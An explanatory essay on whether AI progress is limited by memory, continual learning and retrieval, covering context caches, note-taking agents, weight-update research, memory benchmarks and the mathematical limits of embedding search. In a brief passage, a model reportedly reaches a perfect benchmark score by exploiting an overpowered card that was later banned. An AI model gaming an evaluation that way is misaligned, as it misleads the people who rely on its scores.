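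*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning, gives a historical version of the argument. On this account, people owe most of their advantage over other apes to their readiness to imitate. Discoveries outlived the people who made them, so later generations could learn to count or use the numeral zero without inventing either. If the great obstacle was the loss of knowledge between generations, and imitation removed it, then machines with perfect memory are solving a problem that people have largely solved already. New information about the world remains scarce, and any mind has to gather it by trial and error. The essay presents readers with a hypothetical choice between an IQ of 200 and early access to all the research papers of the next fifty years.

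The argument also fits the history of computing. Computers have stored and searched records far better than people for decades, yet economic growth has not accelerated. This suggests that memory is one bottleneck among many, alongside energy, instruments and manufacturing. But this history is weak evidence about AI, because until recently a person had to read and interpret whatever the computer found.

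Yudkowsky considers a similar objection to his own position, that the first ability to accumulate knowledge might be worth far more than any later improvement in it. If so, a hundred million people who pass on 1% of what they learn could outperform a thousand machines that pass on everything. He answers that people may have taken only the first step. The printing press improved an existing ability to accumulate knowledge, yet it seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which would be odd if most of the benefit had come at the start.

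Defenders of the machine advantage reply that people cannot think directly with a notebook. Towell points out that someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but still has to reason about a few at a time. That person would miss a pattern that involves all 500 together and does not show up in any small group of them. Yudkowsky makes the point with a thought experiment in which an immortal person who cannot understand linear algebra, given enough paper tape, carries out by hand every step of a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann. The tape would then contain an understanding that the person still lacked.

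External stores of information are also slow to use. At Zheng and Meister's reading rates, a 100,000-word book takes three to five hours. The reader also has to know which book to open, and a scientist who doesn't suspect that a relevant paper exists won't know to look for it.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many components affect one another, and AlphaFold can process them together, which a person cannot do. The example is less decisive because people built AlphaFold and now use its predictions, so it is also an external tool of the kind Chollet has in mind. It shows that some problems are too large for human working memory, but people can still get the answers if they are willing to accept them without following the reasoning.

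The reply also implies a limit on what machines can gain from their own notebooks. A model can't use a file until software loads the text into its context window. It can read the file much faster than a person could, and take in more at once, but it still has to find the right file. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for large context windows and well-trained weights than for exact storage on disk.

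How much copying and shared learning would add depends partly on why human research has slowed. Yudkowsky thinks science gains remarkably little from extra scientists. If the cause is poor communication, academic bureaucracy or the years spent schooling each new scientist, machines could do much better. But if problems are getting harder, or each discovery has to wait for the one before, he accepts that a large population of AI researchers would not scale much better than people do.

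### Ample storage and slow learning

A model does not necessarily fill its capacity with useful knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* calculates that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than it estimates English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Real models of that size have learned far less. A model with 7.6 billion parameters got hundreds of Li's factual questions wrong, on museums, bridges, universities and similar subjects.

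Part of the reason is that training text seldom repeats a fact 1,000 times, as the experiments behind the 14-billion-bit figure did. Among well-known subjects in Li's test, models could supply the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Thousands of documents name a famous bridge, but few mention when it opened. Larger models can supply more of these rare facts, possibly because they can store more or because they learn more from each mention.

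Training can involve a lot of repetition. When Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, the runs were long enough for a medium-sized model to make about 57,000 passes through a collection that just filled its capacity, although it may not have needed them all. Large models can sometimes memorise a page after one pass, so neural networks do not always learn slowly. But a fact generally has to appear in many documents before a language model can use it reliably, whereas Standing's students recognised thousands of photographs after seeing each for five seconds.

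Recent models have become better at reasoning because of better training, not more storage. Li compared 30 models of known size on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that scores at a given size rose by about two percentage points a month. Over a similar period, the number of obscure facts stored in a model of a given size hardly changed, so developers still needed more weights to store more facts.

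An AI system can save the result of yesterday's experiment exactly, send it to every copy of itself and keep it forever. But to build that result into the model itself, developers still have to train the weights on it, and today's training methods usually need far more than one example.

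## The view that AI is held back because it does not keep what it learns

Some people think that this dependence on training is the main thing holding AI back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued this in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his production work, such as tidying transcripts, choosing clips to post and drafting essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks, but his main complaint was that they did not improve. A new human editor might start no better, but would notice what the audience liked, think about past mistakes and be much better six months later.

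### Learning on the job

Written instructions are almost the only way a user can teach a language model. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone without letting any student practise. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before attempting a Charlie Parker solo. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

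Models do learn within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its early suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He therefore predicted that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more training data. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does.

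Six months later, Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying a whole industry to build reinforcement learning tasks that taught models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since they, like people, would not need to rehearse every program in advance. But if models will not soon learn this way, Patel argued, AI that can do whole jobs is not close.

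Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel replies that nobody would gain by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A job contains hundreds of such judgements, and they change from day to day.

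Patel considers two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. The second is that pre-built skills only have to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

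If models could keep what they learn, copies of a model could pool what they learned in every job in the economy. Patel thought in June that such a system might quickly become superintelligent with no further improvement in its algorithms. By December he expected more gradual progress. He thought companies would probably release a first, limited form of continual learning in 2026, competitors would soon copy it, and human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had not.

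### A score of zero for storage

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 by adapting tests psychologists use on people. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. They score AI on ten abilities, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
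| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

To test storage, an examiner shows the AI something and asks about it later in a new session, with external tools switched off. In one test the AI reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another it has to reproduce a phone number. A third checks whether the AI still uses the Oxford comma without a reminder a week after a user asks for it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in every category of storage.

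The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models, so there are no comparable figures for 2026 models. A newer model would probably also score close to zero, because the rules leave a model with fixed weights almost nowhere to keep the information. It might still pass the same tests if it could use a file of notes.

Adding up the ten scores implies that perfect storage would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 67. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading the total this way, because they think a system that scored 90 but had no storage would still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They assume that the weakest ability limits the rest, which the scores alone cannot establish.

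Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, estimated with Hiscott how hard each gap would be to close (*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025). They expect ordinary engineering to deal with most of the gaps, including vision, speed and false answers. They think storage, however, needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, though probably not one that reshapes the field. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

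### Keeping the whole record in the context window

The simplest way to give a model lasting memory would be never to end the session. For every token in the window, each layer of the model computes a *key* and a *value*, which are lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, then draws on their values. Software saves the keys and values in a cache so that the model does not have to compute them again. The cache grows by a fixed amount with each token:

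bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A *head* is one of several parallel sets of comparisons in a layer. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, and normally uses two bytes per number. This gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token.

An employee who reads and writes 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) a day, 250 days a year, would get through five million tokens a year, and the cache for them would take up about 1.6 terabytes. The model's weights take up only 0.14 terabytes, and one copy can serve many users at once. Each user needs a separate cache, however, and the model has to read through it for every new token it writes. AI agents use tokens much faster than this employee. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*,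 an essay from early 2026, the evaluation organisation METR allowed models up to eight million tokens for a single task.

Newer designs have made the cache much smaller. In Llama 3 70B, 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with V3, which compresses each token's keys and values into 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, this comes to about 0.07 megabytes per token, or 0.35 terabytes for the year. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six layers attend to only about the last thousand tokens, so a very long cache grows roughly a sixth as fast. Storing each number in one byte rather than two also cuts the cache in half. A model of Llama's dimensions with Gemma's layer pattern and one-byte numbers could hold the year in about 0.14 terabytes, the same size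 as its weights.

The cost of storage is therefore not a fundamental obstacle, although a year of text would still exceed the windows of one or two million tokens that companies offer. A harder problem is that models do not always perform better with more text in view. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tested this by having agents play a long board game and summarise the record either at 250,000 tokens or when the window was about 90% full. With the earlier summary, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points higher, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The longer record may have hurt the first two models because they had trouble finding what mattered in it.

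### Saving notes

Most AI products instead save a shorter record. Chatbots keep a profile of each user and insert it at the start of a conversation, and coding agents read a file of instructions for each project. When the window fills up during a task, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which engineers call *compaction*. The essay on the overhang describes agents compressing hours of work into a few thousand tokens. If an agent summarises 250,000 tokens in 5,000, it discards 98% of the text.

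An agent that summarizes its work has to guess what it will need later. Patel complained that the coding agent Claude Code often undid an improvement he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Reasons and failed attempts are easy to leave out, since they matter only when someone is about to repeat a mistake. Other knowledge, such as an editor's sense of which joke will work, is hard to put into words.

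The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks users can fix much of this themselves. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests writing the reason for an improvement into a code comment, where the agent will see it before changing anything. He adds that Patel could start each session with a set of his past corrections, since a few paragraphs had been enough to improve the model's suggestions. These methods work well for knowledge that someone can state or show in examples, but they leave the user to decide what the model should remember, whereas a human editor decides this unprompted.

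Developers are also training models to manage their own records. In a method called Context-Folding, an agent opens a separate branch for each part of a task and keeps only a short summary when the branch is finished. This reduces the text it needs to keep in context about tenfold. The agent can still leave something important out of a summary, but training can reward it for summaries that prove useful.

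### Changing the weights

People retain what they learn because learning changes the brain, and the equivalent for a language model would be to keep changing its weights. But each weight contributes to many skills and facts. When a training algorithm adjusts the weights only to fit new documents, the model can improve on that material while losing older abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer.

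Companies reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new. They can also store what the model learns from the new data in small sets of added weights, most often using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). These weights take little compute to train and are easy to remove. They work well for small changes but have too little capacity for a large new body of skills.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues tried a more selective approach, which changes only the weights that a new fact uses. Their model contains a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. When it learns a new fact, the training algorithm changes just the slots that this fact activates much more than ordinary text does. The model learned new facts equally well with all three methods tested, but its score on an older set of factual questions fell by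 89% after ordinary training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. However, the test concerned facts, and Patel's editors mostly acquired skills and judgement.

Researchers at Google have designed models that change some of their weights as they process text. Their Titans design adds a small memory network to the main model. When text is surprising, meaning that it would call for a large change to the memory network's weights, a small update stores it. Older memories gradually fade. On a test that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens, a Titans model trained for the task was right more than 90% of the time.

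The same researchers then proposed *nested learning*, in which different parts of a model change at different speeds. The fast parts pick up new information while the slow parts preserve what the model already knows. In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned from text in its context window lost much of its skill in the first language after learning the second. A model with memory that updated at three different speeds kept nearly all of it.

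These experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest built entirely on nested learning had 1.3 billion, although the researchers also modified an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that nested learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made models "forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data, whereas a human learner decides what is worth learning from a day's unsorted experience. Ali Behrouz, who led the research, also doubted that nested learning was enough.

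*Test-time training* updates a model's weights by training it on the text it is reading. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict each passage of a document before it moved on to the next. The model benefited as much from longer documents as a standard model that kept the whole text in view, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at recovering exact details because it had compressed the document. The method also handles only one document at a time, and nobody has shown that a model could accumulate such changes over months of work.

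In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues described a different kind of weight change. They gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model found an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it had finished from those that ran out of tokens, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) suggests that people may come to see Fan's paper as a major turning point. The model did improve itself after training, but it did so by correcting a tendency to run out of tokens, which did not require it to store anything new about the world.

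Even a method that worked perfectly would be expensive to offer to everyone. Companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, and they lose this saving if every user has a different model. The essay on the overhang therefore predicts that companies will start with updates shared by many users, or with large customers who would pay for a model trained on their own code and documents. Small sets of added weights would also be cheaper to store and swap than whole models.

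### The forecasts for 2026

Some people at the leading companies were much more optimistic than Patel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. He suggested training models to learn better from their context, and perhaps updating their weights while they worked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

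The essay on the overhang gives a reason to take such forecasts seriously. Models already have vast memories in their weights and context windows, but nothing transfers information from the context window to the weights. If a method for doing so worked at full scale, models could suddenly become much more capable. A commenter replied that models lack suitable training data for this, because books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, which leaves models with few examples of how to learn.

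By early December 2026, no leading laboratory appeared to have released a general-purpose model that kept updating its weights by learning from its users' work. The closest products were agents that run for long periods. At the end of September, OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots, powered by its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI (2026) describes them in its safety documentation as built on existing model and agent capabilities, which suggests that they make better use of context and saved files rather than learn in a new way.

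If a satisfying solution has to change the weights, Douglas's prediction had not come true with less than a month left. If notes count, whether it had come true depends on how much agents now improve with practice.

### Whether agents improve with practice

Many tests of AI memory measure only whether a model can recall something from an earlier conversation. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents get better at their work with experience. It has six series of tasks, such as writing code in an unfamiliar codebase and forecasting sales. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and the agent has to abandon some of what it has learned.

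They ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once starting afresh every time, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has made up 15 of the 60 points it was missing, a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole record in its context window, gained 25.4%. The table compares this approach with having models keep their own notes.

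| Model | Gain with the whole record | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole record works better than using systems designed to manage memory, but their evidence is mixed. Gemini did slightly better with notes, and Mem0, a commercial memory system, improved GPT-5.4's results as much as the whole record did. A clearer finding is that agents held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. On a series of medical studies, the agents learned almost nothing because they kept picking up misleading correlations, and better storage would not have fixed either problem.

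The systems in this comparison date from the first months of 2026, and each series had only tens of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a longer test using Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten take about a week of work. Agents could take notes and knew that only their last few playthroughs would count. In July 2026, Epoch found no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives.

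Newer models soon did better. Epoch AI measured learning by comparing an agent's best scored playthrough after eight rounds of practice with its best when it had only two playthroughs in total. In July, the difference was roughly zero or negative. By October, practice gained Claude Opus 5.5 five extra objectives in one setting, and other leading models two or three. Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and the best models now score above the median participant. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

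Agents were still poor at managing their notes. An outside audit of the July version found that they left contradictions uncorrected and filled their files with irrelevant anecdotes. Extending practice from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference, so learning seemed to level off early, whereas a good human player can keep improving for dozens of games.

Early testers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, hundreds of times the imaginary employee's year of text. They did not compare the agent's work at the end with its work at the start, so it is unclear whether the agent improved.

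### From a missing ability to a binding constraint

The table of ten abilities contains evidence against the strongest form of Patel's view. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, though both scored zero for storage. In 2026 AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures, and Anthropic's systems took over a quarter of its research and development work with only broad human oversight. All this happened without any public breakthrough in lasting storage. If storage had been the binding constraint on these abilities, improving everything else would have achieved little.

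The same record weakens Patel's dilemma, which assumed that models that needed pre-built skills could not be close to automating research. Companies built in more skills and gave agents better ways to use their context, and the agents became much better at research without learning as people do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected something like this. In a reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that in mid-2025 software agents failed mainly because they got confused or managed their work badly, and that poor learning on the job was not what limited AI at most useful tasks. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people.

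Patel can fairly reply that mathematics and programming suit models unusually well. A proof contains most of what a reader needs to check it, and a codebase is a written record of past decisions. He had already said that summaries would work better in software than elsewhere. His claim was about jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge of one workplace, and the advances of 2026 are weaker evidence about those jobs. Frequent new models don't solve this problem either. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.7 in April to Opus 5.5 by October, which is fast enough to refresh widely used skills. But a new model will lack information about how one laboratory prepares its slides unless its training data included it.

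A more direct test is to ease the limit and see how much performance rises. Epoch did this in July by giving agents an expert's strategy guide, so that they no longer had to discover and remember the lessons themselves. The agents completed only two to 3.5 more objectives out of 21 and remained well below the expert. They kept making tactical mistakes that used up their cards, leaving them with about half as many rounds per day as a skilled player. A more explicit guide later helped more, so part of the problem was the quality of the advice. Still, the agents' ability to use knowledge seems to have limited them at least as much as their ability to keep it.

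Memory made a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup but 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long sessions. The second setup was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline, so it was learning the games quickly. Losing its earlier reasoning probably did hold the model back on these games, and software removed that limit without changing any weights.

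A context window or a good set of notes can substitute for lasting memory if the relevant experience fits in it and the model is capable enough to use it. Epoch has observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice, so general progress alone makes up for some of the missing memory. A lack of lasting storage is most likely to become a binding constraint in work where experience builds up over months and is hard to write down. Many jobs in the wider economy fit that description better than AI research does, because research agents can log every experiment.

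AI research may still involve some unwritten judgement, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets out a test of whether agents acquire it. An agent works through a series of machine-learning problems on a fixed budget, forming ideas, running code and choosing a final solution each time. The test measures whether earlier problems improve its starting point, its choice of what to explore and its results. If carrying experience forward produces large gains, better memory could speed up AI research directly.

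## The view that AI is held back by recall and search

Some researchers think current models fall short at finding the right information when they need it, a problem that would remain even if models kept everything they learned. Models store a vast amount of information in their weights and can reach far more through long context windows and search engines, yet they still fail to produce facts they have stored and miss documents they need. If access is the main problem, developers would gain more from helping models use the information already available to them than from adding more.

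### Stored facts that a model cannot produce

The most direct evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Almost every developer trains models on Wikipedia, so an article shows roughly how a fact first appeared in a model's training data. The team wrote ten tasks for each fact. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

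| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text, then a question asking for the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only a question about who played bass in the group that formed Love and Money | Bobby Paterson |
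| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice, in four versions | Each direct and reverse question with four possible answers | As above |

The completion task and the question in context test encoding. Both give the model about 100 words of the original article, a strong reminder that does not contain the answer. The direct and reverse questions test recall, because they give the model little besides the question itself.

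Each model attempted every task eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding task, and as *known* only if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. Suppose a model completes the article correctly seven times out of eight and always names Paterson, but gives the right band only three times out of eight when the reverse question is in everyday language. The fact is encoded but not known, which Calderon and colleagues call a recall failure.

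They ran the questions with and without *thinking*, the text a model produces before its answer. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out a fact it had never stored.

An analysis of more than four million answers found that the leading models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they otherwise missed. Even with thinking, the leading models could not recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

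Making a model larger helped storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. They peaked at 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking and 33% when they answered with it.

The definitions make recall look somewhat worse than storage, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to show that it has stored a fact but must answer all four questions correctly to show that it can recall it. A model that failed each question 7% of the time, with independent failures, would fail to recall about a quarter of the facts. Scoring explains only part of the gap. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored, so it failed to recall about one in six even when the question presented the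 fact in the same direction as the article.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five percentage points. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the encoded rare facts and 85% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed poor performance on rare facts to a shortage of storage. These results suggest that a large model has often encoded a rare fact but can't recall it.

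Models also do worse when a question reverses the order in which the training text presented a fact, a weakness known as the *reversal curse*. GPT-5's recall fell from 83% on direct questions to 74% on reverse ones. Models seem to learn the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer unaided. When multiple-choice options included the right answer, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. These results count against the explanation that a model learns that Love and Money's bassist was Paterson without learning that Paterson's band was Love and Money. The wording of the question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons.

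Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. The questions need no chain of reasoning, so something else must explain the gain. The models' answers became more consistent with thinking, so it probably doesn't help by varying the answers until one is right by luck. Thinking also recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, far below the rate for stored facts, which suggests that it seldom helps by letting a model work a fact out from others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored, much as people retrieve a name on the tip of the tongue by going over related things. Comparing the two recovery rates is an imperfect test, because a model that lacks one obscure fact probably also lacks the related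 facts it would need to work it out.

### How far the Wikipedia result reaches

Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, and other websites copy and paraphrase its articles, so its facts appear many times in training data. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that models were likely to have stored. Their figure of 95% to 98% doesn't apply to specialist manuals or obscure museums, or to a company's internal records, which were never in the training data. They tested isolated facts, and a model might store and recall a skill quite differently.

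On Li's test of obscure facts, newer models barely outscored older ones of the same size, which seems to suggest that storage is the limit rather than recall. But Li counted only correct answers, which cannot distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but failed to recall. If recall fails most often on rare facts, the models may have stored some of the facts they got wrong. Running the encoding tasks of Calderon and colleagues on Li's questions would show how many.

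Khoja and Hiscott based their optimism about retrieval on how often models make up answers. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific questions that models answer without the internet, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude models made up far fewer. This shows that developers can reduce false answers, but it is weaker evidence about recall, because a model can make up fewer answers by declining to reply when unsure, without recalling more facts.

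On the Wikipedia questions, perfect recall would add at most 11 or 12 percentage points to the score of a leading model that was already thinking, and a model that could look up the article would need no recall. By the test for a binding constraint, recall of single facts looks like a modest limit for any system with a search engine. Calderon and colleagues reply that knowledge in the weights still matters for speed, fluency and combining ideas from different places. A model also can look up a fact only if something prompts it to look.

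### Why one search cannot find everything

Many AI systems search a collection of documents by turning each one into an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the query into a list of the same length, scores each document by how closely its list and the query's, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and returns the highest-scoring documents. The method is fast and can match "car" with "automobile", but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the method has a built-in limit.

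The simplest case has two numbers per document, so every document is a point on a circle. A query is also a point on the circle, and its two best matches are always neighbours. With 46 documents there are 46 neighbouring pairs but 1,035 possible pairs, so no query can return the other 989. Someone who needs two documents from opposite sides of the circle can't get them with one search for two results, however they word the query.

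More numbers allow more combinations, but the limit remains. Two queries that should return different sets have to point in noticeably different directions, and only so many directions fit in a space with a given number of dimensions. Weller and colleagues turn this into a minimum:

dimensions needed ≥ ln(number of possible sets) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here γ (gamma) sets by how much the right documents must outscore the rest. At γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the gap is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows the minimum for a system that can return every possible set of a given size.

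| Documents in the store | Sets of 2 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 713 | 6,177 |

Web search systems mostly use embeddings with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The number of dimensions actually needed is higher than the figures in the table. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the right answers, without having to represent any language, they needed more than 18 dimensions to cover every pair of 100 documents, although the theoretical minimum is four.

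But a search engine does not have to return every possible set of documents, because people ask for only a tiny fraction of them. The proof also can't show which useful sets an engine will be unable to return. To see whether the problem appears in practice, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents that each list what an invented person likes. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two people do. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results.

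In a smaller version with 46 documents, the best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the right documents in the top two. The proof alone can't explain a failure this large, because 12 dimensions are enough for 46 documents and the models had 1,024 or more. Training on similar examples hardly helped. The models seem to use their dimensions badly on this kind of material, which leaves more room for improvement than a mathematical barrier would.

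Keyword search scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the queries and documents used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", keyword search's score fell by 89%, while one leading embedding model's score fell by 39%.

### Searching repeatedly and reading the results

The proof limits what a single query can return, but an agent can send many queries. One of Weller and colleagues' hard queries asks for novels that either date from 1849 or are by George Sand. An agent can search for each group separately and merge the lists. In the extreme, it could collect any 100 documents with 100 searches, since for every document there is some query that matches it best. Weller and colleagues did not test agents, but the geometry implies that repeated search removes the limit if the agent can think of the right queries.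 Repeated search takes more time and tokens, and the agent will still miss documents it has no reason to look for.

An agent can also read the candidate documents instead of relying on their scores. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly in one pass. A model that reads the text can compare each query with every word of every document, whereas an embedding is a summary made before the query is known.

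Reading gets harder as the text grows. A language model turns its comparisons with earlier tokens into shares of attention that add up to one. Suppose one token matters and its score is s points higher than the scores of N irrelevant tokens, which are all equal. Its share is then

e^s ÷ (e^s + N)

If the relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. This is a simplification, because real models make many such comparisons in parallel in every layer. Training may be able to compensate by widening the lead, since a lead of 17 points would restore the 96% share at a million tokens.

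Experiments also suggest that longer inputs can worsen performance, but not that there is a fixed limit. Gemini got its perfect score on a text of probably no more than 20,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's board game, two models did worse with a longer record and a third did better. Google's small Titans model performed well with a million tokens on the task it was trained for. Finding a stated fact is also easier than noticing that two distant passages are relevant to each other, and the board game depends more on noticing such connections.

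Models can't always use the right information when they are given it. The expert's strategy guide at first helped Epoch AI's agents only a little. Supplying information should help much more with single facts, because the model has no further work to do once it has the answer. Search may help even when it doesn't find the answer. In the encoding tasks, the article extracts never contained the missing name, but they helped the models recall many facts that they couldn't recall from a question alone. A page on a related subject might also help a model recall the answer.

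### The discovery objection

For several years the most striking argument that access limits AI rested on the lack of discoveries by AI models. *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Dwarkesh Patel asking why models that had memorised nearly the whole of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two findings about the same symptom pointed to a cure. In 2023 the blog had replied that models might already have made such connections but nobody had asked them. By February 2025 it found this reply less convincing, and Patel had received no good answers.

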